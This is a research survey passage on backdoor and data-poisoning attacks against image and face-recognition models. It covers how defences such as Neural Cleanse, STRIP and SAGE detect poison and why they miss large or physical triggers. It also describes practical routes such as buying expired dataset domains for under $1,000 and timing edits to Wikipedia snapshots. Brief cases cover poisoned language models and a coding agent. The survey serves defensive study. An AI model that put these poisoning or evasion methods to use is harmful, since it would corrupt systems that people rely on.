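Suppose a label has 80 genuine photographs with embeddings around (0, 0) and 20 poisoned ones around (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the embeddings vary most in the first coordinate. A typical genuine photograph scores 1² = 1 and a typical poisoned one scores 4² = 16, so the method removes the poisoned ones. But with 20 genuine photographs and 80 poisoned ones, the average is (4, 0), the scores are reversed, and the method removes the genuine photographs.

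Activation clustering splits the examples under each label into two groups according to the network's internal activations and flags the smaller group. It fails if most of the examples under a label are poisoned.

Clean-label poison can be hard to find even when it is a minority of the images under a label. In one test in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), 100 of the 800 images under a label were poisoned. The spectral signatures method was given the poisoned label and could flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned ones.

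### Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Neural Cleanse examines a finished model. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to any image. This usually requires changing a large part of the image, but if the label has a backdoor, adding something like the trigger is enough. The method therefore looks for a label with an unusually small change. Its anomaly score is

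|size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median),

and a score above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. If the median size is 100 pixels and the median distance from it is 10, a label that needs only 30 pixels scores 4.7. A label that needs 80, perhaps because its trigger is large, scores 1.3 and escapes notice.

STRIP checks each image as it arrives. It blends the image with random clean ones and asks the model to classify every blend. An ordinary face is hard to recognise in such blends, so the model's answers vary. If the image has a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the target label with confidence. STRIP measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities,

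−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

which is 0 if the model is certain and about 3.3 if it considers ten labels equally likely. Low entropy across the blends raises the alarm.

The methods need different kinds of access. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) points out that spectral signatures and activation clustering need the training data and the model's internals. Neural Cleanse needs the internals and some clean data. STRIP needs only clean images and the model's answers, so it also works on a model the user can reach only over the internet.

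### Real objects

Wenger and colleagues tested all four defences on their face-recognition models, which they had backdoored with worn triggers. Poisoned photographs made up a quarter of the training set. They set STRIP to reject 5% of clean images. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged, and the share of poisoned photographs or triggered inputs that the other methods caught.

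| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Spectral signatures flagged 41% of the poisoned photographs, but when the researchers removed the flagged photographs and retrained the models, the attack success rate fell by less than 2%. About 84 of the 143 poisoned photographs with the sunglasses would have remained, more than the 57 that were enough for an attack with pasted glasses in 2017.

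Wenger and colleagues attribute the results to assumptions in the defenses that hold for digital patterns but not for real objects. Activation clustering assumes that triggers and clean images activate different neurons. But a network trained on faces already has features for things people wear, and the activations for clean and triggered photographs overlapped, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.86. STRIP assumes that the trigger stays visible when images are blended, as a patch of bright pixels does, but a real object fades. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change, and sunglasses and bandanas are large. Size can't be the whole reason, because Neural Cleanse missed the small tattoos every time.

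The high proportion of poisoned photographs probably contributed too. They made up about 77% of the photographs under the target's name, so a method that flags the smaller group would flag the genuine ones even if it separated the two groups perfectly. Activation clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74%, higher than the share of poisoned photographs it caught, as one would expect if it often flagged the wrong group.

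### Triggers and ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no method can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto correctly labelled cat pictures in ImageNet, and the trained model then tended to classify other things with hats as cats. A model could learn the same association from unpoisoned data in which many cats happened to wear hats.

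A model can have a backdoor that no attacker planted. For example, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as a tennis ball. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes natural triggers that researchers constructed using three untampered models. The triggers also worked on other models trained on the same data, which suggests that they come from the dataset.

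If someone wears the same red glasses in every photograph, a face recognition model might similarly learn to link the glasses to that person. A detector that flags those photographs has found a real weakness but no evidence of an attack.

Every defence therefore needs an assumption, and Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average score for the given label on examples with a feature, after training on *k* other examples with it. The feature's strength is

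*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more. A backdoor that works must be strong at some point, because *g* has to rise from a low value to a high one. If 50 poisoned examples raise it from 0 to 0.9, the average step is 0.018. If some natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger, so they see no reason for a defence to flag the attacker's trigger first.

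To measure strength, they trained 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10, usually half. They used these networks to estimate how each training picture affects the model's answer on each of the others, and searched for groups of pictures that strongly support one another. They then removed the 10% of pictures that appeared most often in such groups and trained a new model. The next table shows accuracy on test pictures with the trigger, so a high number means the attack failed. The poison rates are shares of the whole training set.

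| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, 1.5% | 20% | 20% | 31% | 85% |
| Dirty-label, 5% | 13% | 13% | 14% | 83% |
| Clean-label, 1.5% | 76% | 83% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 42% | 51% | 86% | 85% |

Spectral signatures worked well against these two clean-label attacks. But both older methods failed against the dirty-label attacks, even though the triggers were digital and only a minority of the examples with the target label were poisoned. Their poor results in the Chicago trial are therefore not limited to triggers that are real objects. *BAN* (2024) suggests a possible reason for such failures. It found that simple triggers, such as patches, leave less prominent traces in a network's features than more elaborate triggers do.

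The new method lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points in eight tests. An earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, did slightly better in six of them. In the test with 5% dirty-label poison, the strongest-feature method failed at first because half the data already contained so much poison that adding more had no effect. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data, and also removed 20% of the pictures instead of 10%. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which a developer wouldn't know.

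Khaddaj and colleagues report that attackers who know about defences based on embeddings can defeat them, and that attackers can also get past defences, such as Neural Cleanse, that assume a small trigger. The researchers tested their own method only on standard attacks.

### Filtering when there is no trigger

A single-input attack has no trigger to search for, but its poisoned examples may still have unusual embeddings. In a feature-collision attack, for example, the embedding of a poisoned frog picture lies among those of planes. Nearest-neighbour filtering compares each picture's label with the most common label among the *k* pictures with the closest embeddings, and removes the picture if the two labels differ. *k* is usually the number of examples per class, which is 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The method needs no verified examples, but it relies on most labels being correct.

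A developer can also crop, mirror or otherwise alter the training pictures at random to disturb the attacker's small changes. Stronger versions blend pairs of pictures and their labels. Ordinary crops and mirroring greatly weakened the convex polytope attack in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, but the gradient matching attack still worked well when the attacker expected these alterations. A good result against an unprepared attacker is therefore weak evidence that this defence works.

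### SAGE

Han and colleagues designed SAGE for a developer who already knows a few of the poisoned examples. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the verified set had only 22 pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. This is far too few to train a classifier, so SAGE compares pictures by their embeddings. The feature extractor that produces the embeddings was trained separately on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 other classes, and the attacker's poison doesn't affect it.

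For each unverified picture *i*, SAGE calculates

*ĝ*ᵢ = Σⱼ exp(*τ* × sim(*i*, *j*)) × *g*ⱼ / Σⱼ exp(*τ* × sim(*i*, *j*)),

where *j* runs over the verified pictures, sim is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and *g*ⱼ is 1 for a poisoned picture and 0 for a clean one. The number *τ*, learned along with the extractor, sets how much the closest pictures dominate. SAGE removes the picture if *ĝ*ᵢ is at least 0.5.

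Suppose *τ* is 13, close to one of the values that training produced. A picture with a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples and 0.6 to all 20 clean ones gets a score of 0.83, and SAGE removes it. If its similarity to the poisoned examples is 0.7 instead, the score is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

The next table compares SAGE with three other filters against the gradient matching attack. The attack poisons 500 of 50,000 pictures and changes each colour value by at most 16. Meta-Sift discards the 1,000 pictures it ranks as least likely to be clean. During training, EPIC drops pictures whose gradients are unlike those of the rest.

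| Defence | Poisoned pictures found | Total removed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |

SAGE found by far the most poison. Across three attacks and three limits on the changes, it found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures and removed at most 2% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed pictures were clean.

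The success rates are harder to interpret. Nearest-neighbour filtering removed 225 of 50,000 pictures, which should hardly affect accuracy, yet accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. The attack success rate also fell from 95% to 10%, although more than 90% of the poison remained. Some other difference between the training runs with and without a defence may have both lowered accuracy and weakened the attack. The count of poisoned pictures found doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence for SAGE.

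On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, and the bullseye polytope attack's successes fell from six in 20 trials to two. Han and colleagues also tested SAGE against four clean-label backdoors on CIFAR-10. It cut the success rate of one from 91% to 13%, but the rates of the other three started at 90% to 94% and fell only to between 27% and 46%.

Training SAGE's extractor takes about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and checking 50,000 pictures takes four minutes. Finding the two poisoned pictures it needs to start with may take much longer. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned, an inspector who misses nothing has to look at about 200 on average to find two. But Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poison of this kind. At that rate, an inspector would have to look at about 1,400. SAGE is therefore better suited to cleaning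 up after a known attack than to routine checks.

The choice of clean examples also matters. When the researchers chose them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean pictures. They didn't test SAGE with a poisoned picture mistakenly verified as clean, or against an attacker who knows about it.

### Removing the people learned fastest

Most of these defences were made for closed-set classifiers. Le Roux and colleagues designed one to use while training the feature extractor of an open-set face-recognition system. They had noticed that an extractor trained from scratch usually learns a backdoor faster than it learns to recognise people, perhaps because a fixed pattern is simpler than a face.

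Early Identity Pruning records how often the network correctly identifies each person in the training data. Every 500 batches, it removes all images of the person with the best record and resets the counts, stopping once it has removed ten people. On all five extractors tested, the attack success rate had fallen to zero by batch 3,000. By then the method had removed six people at most, so the poisoned name must have been among them.

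The method requires no trusted model or clean data. It wrongly discarded the photographs of nine people out of thousands, but the resulting extractors performed about as well as normally trained ones. Those nine people can still enrol in the finished system.

The defence may work less well when a developer continues training an existing extractor, which already recognises most faces and so may not learn the poisoned name first. A lower poison rate could also hide that name, because genuine photographs would make up more of the images labelled with it. Le Roux and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the defence.

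They also recommend including many people in the dataset and limiting the number of photographs of each. With five million photographs and a limit of 500 per person, the photographs under any one name make up at most 0.01% of the data, the rate at which their dirty-label backdoor disappeared. But this limit may not be low enough if the attack depends on the number of poisoned photographs rather than their share.

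### Checking a face-recognition model against others

In *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, Unnervik and Marcel (2022) looked for backdoors in the weights of trained face-recognition networks. They built a statistical model of one layer's weights from 18 clean networks they had trained, then used it to score how unusual the same layer was in other networks. The scores perfectly separated 22 backdoored networks from 12 clean ones.

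The researchers retrained only the last layers of each network, including the one they examined, so they knew where the backdoor would be. The method requires clean training data and enough computing power to train many reference networks. A developer who has both could use one of those clean networks instead. The researchers did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it.

Unnervik and colleagues later proposed a check that needs no training data from either model. It runs each photograph through two face-recognition models and compares their embeddings. The models arrange their embeddings differently, so a simple linear formula first translates one into the form of the other:

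*e*′ = *W* × *e* + *c*.

Training on ordinary face photographs without names produces the matrix *W* and the list *c*. About 13,000 photographs are enough, and training takes seconds. The system raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the translated embedding and the other model's embedding is too low. This should happen when a trigger works on only one model, because the two embeddings then match different people.

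The researchers tested two digital triggers, a large checkerboard and a small square. Each backdoor let one particular person pass as another, whereas the glasses in the 2017 experiment worked for anyone. The results depended heavily on how many false alarms the system allowed.

| Clean photographs that raise an alarm | Triggered photographs missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% to 91% |
| 1% | 1% to 49% |
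| 5% | 0% to 13% |

At the 5% setting, a door that checks 200 clean photographs a day would raise about ten false alarms. Every check also requires running two models.

Le Roux and colleagues write that at least one of the models must be known to be clean. But Unnervik and colleagues also detected backdoors when both models had one, as long as the two backdoors differed. There is a real risk that the models share a backdoor if their developers trained them on the same poisoned photographs. Unnervik and colleagues argue that planting the same backdoor in both models would be difficult, but they didn't test whether an attacker could do it.

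## Evidence from real data supplies, companies and incidents

In laboratory studies, researchers put poisoned examples into the training set themselves. Researchers have also measured real datasets, questioned companies and collected incident reports to find out whether an outsider could do this and whether anyone has.

### Buying part of a dataset

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, each with a caption or a name, and developers download the pictures from those addresses. The picture at an address can therefore change between listing and download. If a website's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put a different picture at the old address. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this split-view poisoning and measures how much of ten datasets an attacker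 could take over by buying expired domains.

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned pictures, for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures. The next table shows what $1,000 would have bought there and in three collections of face pictures. The shares and download counts are minimum estimates.

| Dataset | Pictures listed | Share an attacker could control | Number of pictures | Downloads per month |
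|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2.6 million | 0.17% | 4,400 | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 | 7 |
| PubFig | 60,000 | 0.32% | 190 | 15 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 | 5 |

The attacker can't change the names or captions on the list, but he may still be able to make them wrong. He could buy a domain that hosts photographs of one actor and replace them with photographs of strangers in the same glasses. The list would still give the actor's name, so the new photographs would be dirty-label poison. But a backdoor may need dozens of pictures under one name, and the pictures on the domains for sale may show many different people.

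Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on captioned pictures. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing only ones whose domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. They then trained a CLIP model on the altered copy. In this single-input attack, the model gave the target picture the intended label 60% of the time. That figure is rough because they trained only one model and used ten target labels.

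The attack affects only developers who download the data after the attacker has bought the domains. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged requests for the dataset's pictures on them. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of those pictures. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

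### Safeguards and their limits

A maintainer can prevent this attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture, so that a developer can discard any picture that has changed. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, who then added hashes to six of the datasets, including LAION-400M but none of the face collections. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool.

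Hashes protect only developers who check them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could verify them. Checking can also remove much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would have lost 62% of the available pictures, though most of these had probably just been resized or saved again in another format. A hash also doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when the maintainer listed it.

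Text datasets have a similar weakness. Many language models learn from copies of Wikipedia, which the site makes twice a month by going through its articles in a predictable order. An attacker can insert false text shortly before Wikipedia copies an article, and the copy keeps the text even if an editor removes it from the site an hour later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, although account bans and limits on editing would lower the figure. They advised Wikipedia to copy articles in random order, or to delay releasing each copy so that corrections by trusted editors can be added.

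They also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison a dataset. In the 2018 dataset, they found one domain with a new owner and different pictures, but the owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, more than four million domains hosted at least one changed picture. They inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This makes a large attack on LAION-400M unlikely, but a small one could easily be on a domain they didn't inspect.

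### Everyday objects as ready-made triggers

An attacker who can change labels may not need to add any pictures, because existing collections already show suitable triggers next to other objects. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large collection, for such triggers in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. They treated each kind of object as a point in a network and linked two points if the objects appeared in the same pictures. A good trigger has many strong links. It also needs a group of classes that seldom appear with one another, or the model may learn to associate the wrong object with the target label. They required at least five such classes, each with 200 pictures without the trigger and 50 with it.

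Many objects qualified as triggers, including jeans, doormats, chairs and chain-link fences. Jeans often appear in pictures of guitars and motorcycles. The researchers gave pictures containing a trigger the target label and trained models on datasets made up of 20% such pictures. With three triggers from Open Images, the models gave the target label to an average of 68% of test pictures containing the trigger. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor, so an accuracy test might have revealed the backdoor.

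The audit found pictures that an attacker could use, but no evidence of an actual attack, since the backdoors appeared only after the researchers changed the labels. It may also overstate how easy an attack would be, because none of the clean training pictures contained the trigger. An attacker who relabelled only some of the pictures with jeans would have to overcome the effect of the others, which would still have their correct labels. The method also relies on an accurate list of the objects in each picture, and for ImageNet the researchers had to generate these lists with software.

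The results provide little evidence about glasses on faces, because the researchers excluded triggers related to people, such as eyes and hands, which could set off a backdoor by accident. A similar count in a face collection would still be useful for measuring how common each style of glasses is in clean photographs.

### Which companies are exposed

Public datasets matter less if companies train on their own data and outsiders can't reach it. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI, mostly in Europe and North America. Of these, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. An outsider needs access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs for a trigger attack, and only 4.7% said that outsiders had both.

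The 4.7% probably understates the exposure. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have poisoned it earlier. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned models made by somebody else, which can already contain a backdoor. The figure also leaves out insiders, such as the dishonest employee in the 2017 scenario.

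### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and asked each which attack on machine learning would hurt it most. Poisoning was the most common answer, with ten responses, followed by model theft with six. Backdoored models, a separate option, got four. The sample was small and leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government.

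The researchers suspected that poisoning ranked so high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages in 2016. If so, many respondents may have been thinking of a model that fails publicly rather than one that makes a single hidden mistake. Despite their concern, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they didn't secure their machine-learning systems against such attacks.

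For *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Of these, 17.3% said yes, but many of the descriptions concerned data breaches or ordinary hacking, or were too vague to classify. Two described poisoning. One mentioned only systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". In the other, a partner company's employees stalled or sabotaged the labelling because they feared that automation would take their jobs. This harmed the models generally, so it was closer to availability poisoning than to an attack on chosen inputs.

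The same survey gives reason to be careful with ratings of concern. The researchers included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it lower than the real attacks, but some considered it highly relevant. When the researchers asked about security challenges before naming any attack, seven answers mentioned poisoning and 35 concerned ordinary computer security.

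More recent surveys add little. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security worried more about attacks on machine learning, but 12 people are far too few to estimate how common poisoning is. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the surveys and analyst reports the company checked gave a figure for how often poisoning happens.

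### Real attacks on record

The research organisation MITRE keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2024) bases its case studies on both real attacks and realistic exercises by security testers. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes the cases, labels each as an incident or an exercise. The security company Trend Micro counted only 31 accepted cases from 2020 to 2025.

PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a case marked as an incident, involves a real supply of training data. It reports that in 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had submitted many nearly identical samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. This is good evidence that such a supply accepts manipulated data, but weaker evidence of integrity poisoning, which would require a particular file that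 the attacker wanted a model to misclassify.

A model's training data can also fill up with similar samples by accident. One participant in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues described a malware model that got worse because a badly configured filter had made one malware family far too common in the data.

The catalogue also lists the chatbot Tay as a poisoning case. According to PromptRiskDB, users coordinated to feed it racist language, partly through a "repeat after me" command, and it began to use such language with other people. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. The attack was real, but it damaged the chatbot's behaviour in general and did not target specific inputs.

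Extremists attacked Google's image search by labelling pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers", so that a search for that phrase would return them, according to a textbook published by eCampusOntario. The attackers chose both the input and the wrong answer, as in integrity poisoning. They also chose a phrase that probably had few genuine pictures to compete with theirs. But a search engine can return a picture simply because its caption matches the query, so the case doesn't show that a trained model learned a false association.

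The same doubt applies to a recent campaign on Reddit. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a group called r/poison, founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. Such groups post false stories for AI systems to pick up, and once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The AI may have retrieved the posts during the search without having been trained on them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that other activists want to make models useless altogether, which would be availability poisoning.

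### Demonstrations

Several well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. In *PoisonGPT*, which PromptRiskDB lists as an exercise, the company Mithril Security altered an open language model to output one false claim and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The error was specific, as in integrity poisoning, but the researchers changed a finished model rather than its training data.

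In a more recent example, Microsoft's security researchers published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) on November 12, 2026. The paper discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's program on its user's computer. The poison enters during post-training, when developers adapt a general model to a particular job. Microsoft presents the work as research into what such poison can do, so it counts as a demonstration rather than a recorded attack.

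### Why there is no known case in face recognition

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone poisoning a face-recognition system in use. An early version of MITRE's list, preserved on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, includes three face-recognition cases: a misconfiguration at the company Clearview AI, a physical adversarial attack and a hijacked camera. The two cases it lists as poisoning are Tay and the virus-sharing platform.

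The lack of reported attacks would mean more if successful attacks were easy to notice. Suppose a face-recognition model has been poisoned to identify anyone wearing certain glasses as an authorised employee, and an intruder wears them to open a door. The log shows the employee arriving at 8:40, as usual. If something later goes missing, investigators will probably suspect the employee. The model still passes its accuracy tests, so nobody has a reason to look for poison in its training data.

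Discovering that a certain pair of glasses opened the door wouldn't prove an attack, because ordinary training can also produce backdoors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports 315 of these natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet. To show that somebody planted the backdoor, an investigator would have to find the poisoned photographs, but the developer may no longer have the training data.

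An operator who found poisoned data might not tell anyone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) explains that the database relies on public reports, so it misses incidents that companies don't disclose. Companies willing to report have also lacked guidance on how to describe an attack on an AI system. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a standard format, which the European standards body ETSI has used as the basis for a reporting standard.

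Whether a lack of public reports suggests few attacks depends on how likely each attack is to become public. If that chance were 5%, and independent for each attack, 13 attacks would have a 51% probability of producing no public report, since 0.95¹³ is about 0.51. If it were 90%, even two attacks would both go unreported only 1% of the time. Nobody knows the real figure, but it is probably closer to 5% than to 90% for an attack that leaves accuracy unchanged and looks like a normal log entry.

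Poisoning may also be rare because attackers have easier options. Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed a security analyst who named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and called attacks on machine learning "futuristic". Someone who wants to get through a door controlled by face recognition can hijack the camera or persuade an employee to let him in, without waiting months for a developer to train a model on his photographs.
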